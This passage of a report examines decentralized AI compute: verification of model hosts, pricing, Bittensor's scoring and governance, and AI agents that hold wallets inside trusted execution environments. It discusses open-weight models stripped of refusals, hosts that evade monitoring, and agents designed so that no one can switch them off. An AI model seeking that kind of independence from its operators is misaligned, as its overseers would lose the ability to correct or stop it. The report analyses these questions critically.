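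Lighter proofs check only a sample of the calculation. The host commits to a record of the model's internal values, and the checker inspects a randomly chosen path through it. This adds only milliseconds and catches a host that ran a different model, but it is weaker against a host that fabricates the record.

Customers can also test, without the host's help, which model a host is running. For example, they can ask the model for a random number several hundred times and compare the distribution of answers with that of a copy they trust. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses one-token answers like these to fingerprint models, and warns that a host could learn to recognize published test questions and send only those to the real model.

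Such tests also work better on some models than on others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier based on letter patterns perfectly separated a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 70B from the original, scoring 1.00. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the classifier scored 0.53, barely better than chance.

For open-weight models, rerunning a random sample of answers looks like the best-value way to check them, because anyone can download the model and do it. This offers no privacy, though, so a customer with confidential documents needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) or their own machine.

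### What measurements show about price, reliability and use

Compute networks mainly advertise low prices. Akash Network says that inference on its network in 2025 cost 70–85% less than on SageMaker, Amazon's managed machine-learning service. Theta, a competitor, has advertised savings of 50–70%. Allen and colleagues found no systematic benchmarks to confirm these figures.

They also consider the price of a processor-hour misleading. A processor that costs $2 an hour and produces a million tokens in that time costs more per token than one that costs $3 and produces two million. Ordinary prices are also hard to determine. The chief financial officer of Overclock Labs, who buys and sells processor time, complained in a November 2026 Akash release that almost all the deals he could compare prices with are private.

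The best independent measurements cover the wider market for hosted open-weight models rather than Akash or Chutes. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to competing hosts of six models. For the same model and task, prices differed by a factor of up to 8.8 and response times by a factor of up to 68. Eleven hosts of Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40% and 75% on the same short mathematics test. One host of that model did almost normally on knowledge questions but very poorly on multi-step reasoning.

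More expensive hosts were faster, but price had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05) or availability (0.00). Customers who tested the hosts first could save a lot, because the cheapest host that was reliably available and scored within five points of the best typically cost half as much as the most expensive one. The best choice changed in 4 of 17 cases within 13 days, as hosts became unavailable, came back, left the market or got worse. Poor settings and overloaded machines can spoil a customer's answers much as fraud would, so He and colleagues don't need to assume fraud to explain the differences.

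*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that listed prices tended to cluster near the price charged by the model's developer, while speed, reliability and the length of text a host would accept varied more. The researchers work for AI Ping, the service that supplied the data.

Reliability figures for the decentralized services come mainly from the projects themselves. MPost's *Akash Network Rolls Out AkashML* (2025) repeats a claim of 99% uptime for AkashML, which sells answers from models running on Akash's hosts. That would allow about seven hours of downtime a month. People who rent machines directly must also watch their balance, because Akash sends no automatic warning when a deposit runs low, and the job stops when it reaches zero.

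Use of these networks is small. Akash reported just over 1,000 graphics processors in 2025, busy 60% of the time on average, whereas Meta used 16,384 to train a single model. Akash announced in its *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) that customers had spent $5 million since the project began, a total that would rise even if quarterly spending fell. Figures from the research firm Messari, relayed by the exchange MEXC, show that new leases rose 27% that quarter while lease revenue fell 45%.

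Javed also reports that AkashML reached 1.7 billion tokens a day. That volume would bring in only $680 a day at $0.40 per million tokens, which is roughly what Akash says an ordinary cloud would charge for the output of a 70-billion-parameter model.

Claimed capacity can far exceed actual capacity. io.net lists 327,000 devices, including fake ones from a 2024 attack, but Wu puts the number active on a typical day at about 2,000 to 7,000, or 1–2%. No independent body monitors such claims.

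A more extreme case is Pearl, a network that pays people in tokens for what it markets as useful work. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) examined 8,012 of its workers and found that they produced no inference, while the network drew 112 megawatts. Rents for cheap graphics processors on vast.ai, an ordinary marketplace, rose 90% within two weeks of the release of a program for earning Pearl's tokens. General demand for AI may explain part of the rise.

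Chutes has paying customers, but their payments don't cover its costs. Wu, citing the research firm Pine Analytics, reports that it paid out 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earned from customers. Bittensor funds these rewards by issuing new tokens, and it halved the amount it issues in December 2025, which should narrow the gap. A low price on Chutes therefore reflects the subsidy and is little evidence of whether scattered machines can run models more cheaply than a data center. Allen and colleagues expect small jobs to be cheaper on compute networks. This is plausible because owners may have hardware that would otherwise sit idle, but nobody has yet measured it properly.

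### Safeguards that the developer loses

A company that runs its own model can withdraw it, and can also monitor and restrict how people use it. OpenAI, for example, can close the account of someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a cyberattack, and it can look for patterns of abuse across its customers. It can do this because every request passes through its servers. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, others can run the model on different computers, so requests no longer have to pass through the developer's servers.

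A review of open-weight risk management by Casper and colleagues (2026), cited by Hu and Rong, identifies 16 unsolved technical problems. It concludes that input and output filters, usage policy enforcement and central monitoring can't provide reliable assurance for open-weight models.

A compute network still allows some safeguards. AkashML and io.net have accounts, so they could ban a customer, and a host that sells a model's answers could keep logs and filter requests. But the customer can go elsewhere. Of the 29 hosts that AI Ping listed in late 2025, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, so someone banned by one could try 22 others. On Akash, a customer whose host ends the lease can post the same job again and get bids from other owners within minutes. Customers who rent a whole machine can also load a version of the model that someone has trained not to refuse requests.

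Recall fails for a similar reason. Meta could publish a safer Llama and ask everyone to delete the old one, but each host would decide whether to comply. People are slow to switch even when there is no dispute. AI Ping recorded steady use of older Qwen and DeepSeek versions after newer ones came out.

The buyer's interests and the public's conflict most directly over monitoring. The owner of an ordinary rented machine might notice that a customer is running a scam. But the TEE that would let Alice trust Bob with her contracts would also keep him from discovering that another customer was using his server to write phishing emails.

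## How token rewards direct a network and who controls it: Bittensor

A compute network such as Akash pays by the hour, regardless of output. Bittensor pays for results, such as an accurate answer or a better-trained model, whose quality no meter can measure. Its designers therefore needed strangers to judge each other's work and had to give them a reason to judge honestly. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded the project in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Covenant AI later trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, and Chutes sells inference there.

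### How new tokens become pay

Bittensor's token is TAO. As with Bitcoin, the supply is capped at 21 million, and the rate at which new tokens appear halves periodically. In March 2026 one TAO cost about $345 and the tokens in circulation were worth $3.4 billion, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026).

The new tokens, called emissions, go to 128 subnets. Each subnet is an ongoing contest in one kind of AI work, such as training language models, generating images or predicting how proteins fold. It has an owner, who writes the rules, and up to 256 other participants. Miners do the AI work, rather than solving puzzles as Bitcoin miners do, and validators test and score them. Miners get 41% of the tokens a subnet pays out, validators get 41% and the owner gets 18%. TAO holders who don't want to test miners can stake their tokens with a validator and receive a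 share of the validator's pay.

The rule for dividing emissions among the subnets has changed twice. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided each subnet's share. An upgrade named Dynamic TAO then gave each subnet its own token, known as alpha, and a pool in which people swap TAO for alpha. Since a second change in late 2025, called Taoflow, a subnet's share has depended mainly on how much TAO flows into and out of its pool. If investors move 1,000 TAO from an image subnet to a protein subnet, the protein subnet will receive more of the new tokens and the image subnet fewer.

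Miners and validators earn alpha, so whenever they sell it to pay for electricity, TAO leaves the pool and the subnet's share tends to drop. A subnet therefore needs a steady supply of buyers to maintain its share. These may be customers, but people who buy only because they expect the price to rise have the same effect.

### Yuma Consensus, with an example

Within a subnet, an algorithm named Yuma Consensus turns the validators' scores into pay. The project's own description, Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, says the algorithm relies on a median in which each validator counts in proportion to stake. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a Swiss guide, instead describes it as an application of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain according to each member's contribution. The project's description contains no such calculation.

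The blockchain runs the algorithm every 360 blocks, or about every 72 minutes:

1. Each validator i gives each miner j a score, Wᵢⱼ. One validator's scores add up to 1.
2. For each miner, the blockchain finds the consensus score, Cⱼ. This is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake were willing to give, counting those who gave more.
3. It cuts every score above Cⱼ down to Cⱼ.
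4. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's share of the stake, Sᵢ, and adds up the results: Rⱼ = Σ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ).
5. Miner j receives Rⱼ divided by the total for all miners.

Suppose three validators score two miners, Carol and Dan. Carol does most of the useful work, but Eve, the smallest validator, has a private deal with Dan.

| Validator | Share of stake | Score for Carol | Score for Dan | Score for Dan after the cut |
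|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 45% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 35% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Eve | 20% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Only Eve, with 20% of the stake, gave Dan more than 0.2. The consensus score for Dan is therefore 0.2, and the blockchain cuts Eve's 0.9 to match. Nobody gave Carol more than her consensus score of 0.8, so her scores don't change. Weighted by stake, the totals are 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66 for Carol and 0.2 for Dan, which gives Carol 77% of the miners' pay and Dan 23%.

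The cut only partly corrects for Eve's dishonest scores. If she had scored honestly, Dan would have received 20%. The algorithm lowers scores that are too high but doesn't raise those that are too low, so Eve's score of 0.1 still slightly reduces Carol's share.

A second mechanism makes the deal a bad one. Validators build up bonds in the miners they back and earn tokens when those miners succeed. Each subnet can set a penalty that shrinks the bonds of validators who score a miner above the consensus. With the penalty at its maximum, Eve's 20% of the stake earns her only 7% of the validators' pay. The results below are for every 1,000 tokens the subnet pays out and ignore the moving average that spreads changes in bonds over many rounds.

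| Case | Carol | Dan | Eve | Dan and Eve together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve scores honestly | 328 | 82 | 82 | 164 |
| Eve cheats and nothing is cut | 271 | 139 | 82 | 221 |
| Eve cheats and the cut and penalty apply | 315 | 95 | 29 | 124 |
| Eve has 60% of the stake and cheats | 57 | 353 | 342 | 695 |

In the last row, Eve's scores set the consensus, so the protection works against Alice and Bob. The blockchain cuts their honest scores of 0.8 for Carol to 0.1 and leaves Eve's 0.9 for Dan unchanged.

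Bittensor's guarantee assumes that holders of most of the stake are honest, but an honest majority is not always enough. In the project's simulations, an honest group with 60% of the stake kept that share only if it also did at least 60% of the useful work when validators agreed perfectly about quality, or 73% when their scores varied widely. Cheating is easier to hide when honest validators disagree, and they will disagree more about essays than about arithmetic.

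### Ways to game the scores

Validators earn by staying close to the consensus, and testing miners costs money, so they have an incentive to copy other validators' published scores instead. The main countermeasure, in use since July 2024 according to CVJ.CH, is for validators to submit their scores encrypted and reveal them later, so that copiers have only old scores to work from. This hurts copiers only if the miners' ranking changes in the meantime. In a subnet where the same miner always wins, copying old scores works just as well. Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights* describes a further option that ties validators' earnings more closely to the performance of the miners they back and helps them bond quickly to good newcomers, which copiers would tend to find late.

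Miners can take shortcuts too, by doing well only on what the validators test. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a design for training one model across many miners, has validators rerun part of a miner's calculations and compare the results. The validator follows a randomly assigned miner through an entire stage of training, so the miner can't work properly for a few minutes and then stop. Scores also expire after a fixed time, so miners can't keep earning from old work.

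Rerunning catches skipped work, but it doesn't help when the test is bad, because a miner who does exactly what the test rewards has broken no rule. The owner writes the test and runs it outside the blockchain, and Yuma Consensus only checks that validators agree on the scores.

### How concentrated the stake is

Everything above works only if no one like Eve holds half of a subnet's stake. For *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) collected 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together form a 51% majority of the stake. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

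Rewards also tracked stake more closely than performance. The correlation between stake and reward was between 0.80 and 0.95 for validators and between 0.50 and 0.80 for miners. The correlation between a miner's reward and the trustworthiness score that validators gave it was only 0.10 to 0.30.

These percentages are hard to interpret. A subnet has at most 256 places at a time, yet Lui and Sun count between 10,000 and 20,000 wallets in the largest ones, presumably everyone who held a place over the two years. Depending on the count, one percent can mean two wallets or two hundred. One person can also own many wallets, and a single validator may hold stake that hundreds of people delegated to it. Both researchers work at FLock.io, a rival decentralized AI project. Their data ends the day before Dynamic TAO replaced the rules for valuing subnets, so it can't show how concentrated stake is now.

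They proposed capping the stake counted from any one wallet at the 88th percentile, and found that this would increase the number of wallets needed for a majority. The cap would be less effective against one person with several wallets.

### Who can change or stop the blockchain

Stake decides who gets paid, but not who runs the blockchain. On Ethereum, anyone with enough ether can become a validator and help produce blocks. According to Bittensor's *Chain consensus*, only machines on an approved list can do so on Bittensor, a system called proof of authority. Other people can run a copy of the blockchain and check it, but neither that nor owning TAO gets them onto the list. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* says the Rao Foundation, where Steeves is a developer, operates the approved machines.

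A second power is root permission ("sudo"), which lets its holder change the blockchain's rules. Bittensor's *Governance* assigns it to the Triumvirate, three employees of the Opentensor Foundation. Any two of them can use their keys to upgrade or pause the blockchain. The foundation has not named the three. Staking TAO influences which subnets receive emissions but gives no vote on upgrades.

The formal checks have weakened. In June 2025 Bittensor's documentation still described a Senate of large stakeholders whose majority had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. Developers have since removed the Senate from the code.

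The Opentensor Foundation has stopped the blockchain at least once. On July 2, 2024, a thief who had planted key-stealing code in a fake version of Bittensor's software began emptying users' wallets, taking about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), the thefts started at 7:06 p.m., the foundation noticed at 7:26, and by 7:41 it had put the block-producing machines behind a firewall, which froze every transaction. Transactions were still frozen two days later.

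Most users probably welcomed this, and nobody could have done the same for victims of a theft on Bitcoin. But the foundation could also use its power to freeze a thief's transfers within 15 minutes against anyone else, and a court or government that wanted to stop Bittensor could go to the foundation.

### The Covenant AI dispute

Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, a month after announcing the 72-billion-parameter model that had become the network's best advertisement. It had run three subnets, for pre-training (Subnet 3), computing power and fine-tuning. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that the promise that "no single entity controls" the network was a lie. He called the Triumvirate "decentralization theatre" and said that Steeves controlled its decisions and deployed changes whenever he liked. The Block reported the statement in *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) and Steeves's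 answers the next day in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

| Dare's charge | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so. He sold some of his alpha because the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all their rewards, and the sale affected emissions as anyone's would |
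| He took away Covenant's control of its own chat channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting "genuine, honest criticism", then restored the ability |
| He declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete | He did not know what this referred to |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

Both men could be right about emissions. Neither article mentions a root transaction cutting Covenant off, which would have left a public record. But a subnet's income depends on flows into and out of its pool, so an investor with a big enough position can lower that income by selling, without special permission. Steeves was a major backer of these subnets. Fish, the pseudonymous owner of another subnet, said that the sale was about 5% of Steeves's holdings, and that Steeves had built the first versions of two of Covenant's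 subnets and given Dare the key to one of them.

Steeves did not respond to the broader charge that he controlled the Triumvirate. He had stepped down as the Opentensor Foundation's chief executive in February, so he was no longer formally in charge of the people who hold the keys.

Dare's conduct damaged his standing more than his argument. Within hours of publishing the statement, he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO (some $10 million), according to public records cited in TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*. TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours, and later to about $262. TAO Daily, a news site friendly to Bittensor, calls this an 18% collapse, but the prices it gives show a 22% fall. It also estimates that the subnets' tokens lost $300 million in value. Many of those who lost money were miners and small investors who had backed Dare's work, and much of the community called his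 exit a "rug pull", a term for founders cashing out and abandoning their investors. TAO Daily found that even harsh critics of the exit saw some merit in his complaint about governance.

Two months later Steeves conceded much of it. In an essay summarized in TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* (Const is his online name), he wrote that Bittensor is not decentralized in the way Bitcoin is, and that he and a small group of trusted engineers set its direction. He also led Teutonic, the project that took over Subnet 3.

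His first remedy, announced on the night of Covenant's departure, was "lock-based" ownership, under which a team keeps its subnet by locking up tokens for a long time. Investors would see well in advance if an owner unlocked them, and could shift their support to another team. By May, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, he was saying that the system, named Conviction, would launch in three days, and promising governance on the blockchain itself by summer. These locks would make a sudden exit like Dare's harder, but they don't affect the root keys.

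### Control as a passing stage

Steeves defends central control as temporary. He argues that AI moves too fast to govern by vote, and that a network that decentralizes too early gets stuck with mediocre rules. He points out that Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, ran it for its first two and a half years and then disappeared. He says Bittensor has already decentralized the parts that nobody can fix later. Its founders kept no tokens at the start, anyone can join a subnet, and 128 separate teams run the subnets. He expects to give up the keys by about December 2027.

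The argument about tokens is fair, since a founder's large holding is very hard to redistribute later. The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker. Anyone could produce Bitcoin blocks from the first day, and users could refuse to install Satoshi's updates, whereas two keys can change Bittensor's rules for everybody. Bittensor has also been running for more than five years, and a slide deck from Bittensor (2023) listed "Sudo Decentralization" on its roadmap for 2023–2024. The conditions for the handover also leave a lot to Steeves's judgment. They include removing teams that only extract money from the network, and he says he doesn't listen to operators he thinks use decentralization as a shield.

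Bittensor's *Governance Plan* sets out a future process for approving changes, none of which was in operation as of August 2026. Under the plan, one of up to 20 selected proposers submits a change, and two of the three Triumvirate members must approve it within seven days. It then goes to as many as 32 reviewers, made up of the 16 largest eligible stakeholders and the owners of 16 highly valued subnets. They have one to two days to respond. The change fails if 51% of them vote no and takes effect if they do nothing.

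The plan would end the Triumvirate's power to act alone, but no change could reach the reviewers without the Triumvirate's approval. There would be only 32 reviewers, even when fully staffed, and 17 of them would have to organize against a change within two days to stop it.

A broader vote might not spread power much further, judging by DAOs that already have one. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 large DAOs on Ethereum. In 39 of them, ten holders had more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six require holders to register before they can vote, and on average holders had registered only 21% of the tokens in circulation. Many of the unregistered tokens are held at exchanges such as Coinbase, which generally don't vote with them. When Binance registered to vote in Uniswap's DAO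 in 2022, the outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake.

Turnout is also low. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese et al., 2025) reviews a study of 342 DAOs in which average participation was 6.3%, compared with 70–80% at traditional corporations. Voters who each held more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power.

Some of this concentration comes from measures meant to protect the vote. If tokens carry votes the moment someone buys them, an attacker can buy a majority, vote to empty the treasury and sell. Of 28 attacks on DAOs in one study that Pahari and colleagues cite, 10 worked by buying votes this way. Several DAOs therefore require voters to lock up their tokens, sometimes for as long as four years, and none of the DAOs in the sample that did this had suffered such an attack. But most people don't want to lock up their money for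 that long, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, now controls 53% of the voting power in the Curve DAO, and another, Aura, controls 65% in Balancer.

Bittensor already has intermediaries, the validators to whom TAO holders delegate their stake. The locks in Conviction could encourage more of them because, like Curve holders, investors who want a say over a subnet without tying up money for years have a reason to use an intermediary.

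## AI agents that hold their own money and keys

Whoever holds the private key to an AI agent's wallet can spend its money, just as whoever holds the root keys on Bittensor can change the network's rules. So if a project claims that its agent has its own money, the first thing to find out is who has the key.

### Why agents use crypto wallets

Banks ask new customers for a passport or a company registration. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that this shuts out AI agents, which have no legal status and can't obtain such documents. Creating a blockchain key requires no documents, so a program can start receiving money within seconds. Xu also argues that low-fee blockchains make tiny payments practical. Card processors charge around $0.30 plus a percentage, which is too much for a single database lookup priced at a tenth of a cent.

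Most agents don't need to avoid a bank's identity checks, though. An agent that books a company's travel can use the company's card, and Allen and colleagues point out that programs already use ordinary financial services. The lack of identity checks on blockchains matters mainly for an agent whose owner wants to stay hidden or one that has no owner.

### Who holds the key

Suppose Alice gives an agent $500 to buy data for her. She could arrange the key in four ways:

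- **Alice holds it.** She puts the key in a file on her server, and the agent's software reads it whenever it signs a payment. Alice can take the money back at any time, but so can anyone who breaks into the server.
- **A company holds it.** The agent asks the company to sign each payment. The company can set a daily limit, refuse a suspicious payment or freeze the account, so Alice has to trust it much as she would trust a bank.
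- **Several people hold it jointly.** A smart contract can require two signatures out of three. Alternatively, the group can split one key into shares and sign together without anyone ever seeing the whole key. This suits a large treasury, but if people must approve every payment, the agent can only make suggestions.
- **The agent's program holds it.** The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to stop everyone else, including Alice, from reading the key.

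One key controls all the money in an ordinary Ethereum account. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes newer accounts that run on smart contracts and can have more detailed rules. For example, Alice could keep a master key and give her agent a second key that can spend up to $20 a day and expires on Friday. A thief who steals the agent's key on Monday can take at most $20 a day until Alice cancels the key or it expires. Setting up such an account costs about 18 times as much in network fees as a simple transfer, and researchers have found that combining two of the main standards creates new ways to attack it.

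A limited key is probably the best choice for most people, since the agent can buy things without asking and the owner can still stop it. Making an agent independent of its owner requires the fourth arrangement.

### How a TEE keeps a key secret

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read the memory of every program, so the machine's owner can find any key stored there. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that blocks this access. Most phones use one to protect data such as that used for face recognition. Server processors from Intel and AMD have them too, and Nvidia made the feature generally available on its H100 AI processors in 2024. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which using the TEE slowed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all. An agent can therefore run its model inside a TEE and keep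 its wallet there too.

Suppose Alice wants to create an agent whose money even she can't take, and she rents Bob's server to run it:

1. Bob's processor loads the program into a protected area of memory. Bob can still start and stop the program, but he can't read or change what is inside.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program's code. Changing a single character would produce a different fingerprint.
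3. The program picks a random private key inside the protected area and works out the wallet's address. Only the address leaves the TEE.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the address. This is remote attestation. The signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer.
5. Carol, who is thinking of sending the agent money, checks the signature. She also builds the program from Alice's published source code and confirms that the fingerprints match.

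Carol now knows which program controls the wallet, but not whether the program is any good. If it contains a line that sends Alice all the money on New Year's Day, the attestation will still be valid. Carol will find that line only if she reads the code, which she can't do if Alice keeps it secret. Attestation also doesn't cover anything outside the TEE. If the program sends its questions to a company's model elsewhere, the company could change the model without changing the fingerprint.

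If the key exists only in the TEE's memory, a power cut destroys it and nobody can ever spend the money. A project can solve this by storing an encrypted copy that only approved programs can open, but somebody has to approve those programs. If Alice can approve an improved version of the agent, she can also approve a version that hands her the key. She loses that power only if nobody can update the agent, which also means nobody can fix its bugs.

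Carol therefore has to trust whoever wrote the code, anyone who can update it, and the chip maker. Allen and colleagues note that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake TEE, and that nothing in the design would reveal this.

She also has to trust Bob more than the name "trusted execution environment" suggests. Allen and colleagues explain that TEEs are designed to resist hostile software, and that designers gave up some protection against physical attacks in the current server versions to support more memory. Large cloud companies make up for this by guarding their buildings, but a server on a compute network may be in a stranger's garage. Agents that run on strangers' machines so that no company can control them therefore use TEEs where their protection is weakest.

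Researchers have broken such hardware several times. Some attacks required physical access to the machine, but at least one used only software, the kind of attack TEEs are supposed to withstand. The attackers could extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations. A thief who gets an agent's key this way can empty its wallet, and no bank will reverse the transfer. With a forged attestation, Bob could persuade Carol to send money to a program he had altered. Manufacturers fix flaws, but a fix doesn't protect an agent whose key has already leaked.

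### One payment from start to finish

The most widely used payment protocol for agents is x402. Suppose an agent wants to buy a weather forecast for a tenth of a cent:

1. The agent requests the forecast from the weather service's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", which had been part of the web's standards for decades but was hardly ever used. The reply includes the price and the address to pay.
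3. The agent's software signs an authorization to move $0.001 in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the company Circle, to that address.
4. The agent repeats its request with the authorization attached. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a business that checks it, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The USDC moves to the service's wallet, and the server sends the forecast.

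The facilitator can refuse to submit the payment, but it can't raise the amount or send the money elsewhere, because either change would invalidate the signature. The agent doesn't need ether for fees, so a wallet with a few dollars of USDC is enough.

The blockchain records the transfer but not the forecast. If the server takes the money and sends nothing, the agent has no equivalent of a card refund. The payment also depends on Circle, which can freeze USDC and, according to Allen and colleagues, does so when authorities request it under sanctions. A TEE might stop Alice from taking her agent's dollars, but Circle could still freeze them.

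### How many payments are real purchases

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 25.3 million x402 payments on the Base network between January 1 and June 23, 2026, or about 145,500 a day. Counting from September 17, 2025, they found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. Shen and colleagues' 432,913 payments all went through one payment contract, whereas Ling and colleagues covered 30 facilitators.

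Identifying x402 payments takes some guesswork because, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), they look the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorized in advance. Ling and colleagues therefore counted only transfers submitted by known facilitators.

A bigger problem is that fake payments cost almost nothing. The facilitator pays the network fee, and someone who pays their own wallet still has the money. Some websites also rank services by their number of payments, which gives operators a reason to inflate it. Ling and colleagues traced where the money came from before each payment and where it went afterward:

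| Type of payment | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to a linked group of wallets | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the recipient is outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

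Only $187,861 of the unattributed money went to a service listed in Coinbase's public catalog. Genuine purchases over the nine months therefore totaled between $187,861 and $20.3 million, the combined value of the last two rows. The lower figure leaves out real services that aren't in the catalog, and the upper figure includes all the internal payments.

The shares cover the whole period, and those for 2026 alone are probably different. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, which accounts for most of the first row. The number of payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator introduced a fee on January 1, 2026, although some of the biggest operators were winding down at about the same time.

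One operator, lnpay, shows what internal payments can look like. It gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and they made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the wallet that had funded the others, so the exercise cost less than $7,000. Ling and colleagues don't accuse anyone of deception. A company could be using such transfers to track real customers' spending, but the transfers are not purchases between independent parties.

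Many of the remaining payments look like tests. The catalog listed 25,163 paid services on Base, but these had only 811 recipients between them, and 624 of those had ever received a payment. Half of the 624 had each earned less than $3.96 in total, about what a developer might spend testing their own service. The researchers also contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, and only 474 returned a working payment request.

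Other estimates fall near the top of Ling and colleagues' range. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* estimates x402's adjusted volume at about $15 million, across 109.6 million transactions since May 2025. An analysis by Visa and the data company Artemis, reported in The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, attributes about 90% of the spending to roughly 4,000 wallets. A rival protocol, built by the payments companies Stripe and Tempo with contributions from Visa, handled about $25,000 in the first weeks after its March 2026 launch.

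Judging by the timing of the payments, the real customers are probably agents that people use during their working day, not agents earning their own income. Wallets that bought from catalog services were mostly active during part of the day, as people are, while the linked groups were active at almost the same rate around the clock.

### Truth Terminal and the agents that followed

Truth Terminal, the best-known agent with money, began as performance art. The artist Andy Ayrey launched it in June 2024 as a chatbot with a Twitter account. It posted absurd and often obscene jokes and asked for money. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. He got no stake in return, so the payment is better described as a gift than as an investment, the term used in *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025).

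That October, fans created a token named Goatseus Maximus, after one of the bot's running jokes, and sent some of it to the bot's wallet. Truth Terminal promoted the token to its followers, and the token's market value peaked near $1 billion the following month. The bot's holdings were a small fraction of that, but were worth more than $1 million on paper.

Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing its account and wallet independently, but Ayrey reviewed the bot's posts before they went out and controlled the wallet. Although it was new for a model to write the jokes that attracted the money, Truth Terminal was, in the terms of the list above, an agent whose operator held its key.

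By late 2025 the token had lost well over 90% of its peak value. Ayrey had also set up a nonprofit, the Truth Collective, to look after the bot's assets, so people still controlled the money.

Truth Terminal's success inspired many imitators, and ElizaOS made them easy to build. The framework handles the agent's personality, memory and connections to social media and blockchains, so a developer mainly has to describe a character and supply a model and a wallet. In a standard installation, the developer puts the wallet's private key in a settings file, so the operator holds the key. The framework can run inside a TEE on Phala's compute network, but it doesn't do so by default. The ai16z project, where ElizaOS began, took the framework's name in early 2025 after Andreessen's firm, a16z, objected to the similar name. Virtuals Protocol, a competing toolkit, lets people with little programming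 experience create an agent and sell a token linked to it.

Hu and colleagues put the market value of AI agents that hold their own money and keys at $10 billion in December 2024, while Xia and colleagues cite $8.6 billion for the same month. Shen and colleagues followed 77 projects that had a market value in April 2025. By September 2026, 65 were still listed as AI-agent projects, and the median project among those 65 had kept 22% of its value. Trading agents had kept 9%, though that figure comes from a handful of projects.

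Shen and colleagues also sorted 855 current projects by what they do. They found that 278 offer financial services, such as automated trading or market analysis, while only 10 involve agents that help run an organization, such as by voting in DAOs on behalf of token holders. The researchers counted 530,266 entries in ERC-8004, the shared registry of agent identities, but anyone can register as many agents as they like, and on one blockchain 54 addresses had registered an average of 33 each.

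None of these studies counts the agents whose operators can't access the key. Tokens, registrations and payments are visible on the blockchain, but a wallet controlled by a TEE looks like one controlled by a person. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the project publishes an attestation and someone checks it.

### Does a wallet make an agent autonomous?

Allen and colleagues argue that wallet companies' frequent claim that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own confuses automation with autonomy. An agent can be autonomous in that it decides what to do based on what it perceives and learns, as many current agents do to a considerable degree, or in that nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy. It lets the agent make payments without asking a person each time, which an ordinary bank's software could also do, and the operator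 can still turn off the server.

Most AI agents, including Truth Terminal, remain under the control of the people who run them. An experiment in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) shows that even very strong cryptography doesn't change this. Suzuki built a tiny agent whose neural network is calculated from its private key, and a blockchain checked at every step that nobody had swapped the network for another. The agent ran for about two and a half days, and Suzuki had to resume it twice from the host computer. Suzuki acknowledges that whoever runs the host can still stop the agent or seize it.

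Supporters of independent agents answer that TEEs and rented machines take these powers away from the operator. Hu and colleagues write that when an agent keeps its keys in a TEE, neither cloud administrators nor dishonest machine owners can "reach into the jar". How far this answers the objection depends on which power is at issue:

| Arrangement | Who can take the money | Who can change the program | Who can switch it off |
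|---|---|---|---|
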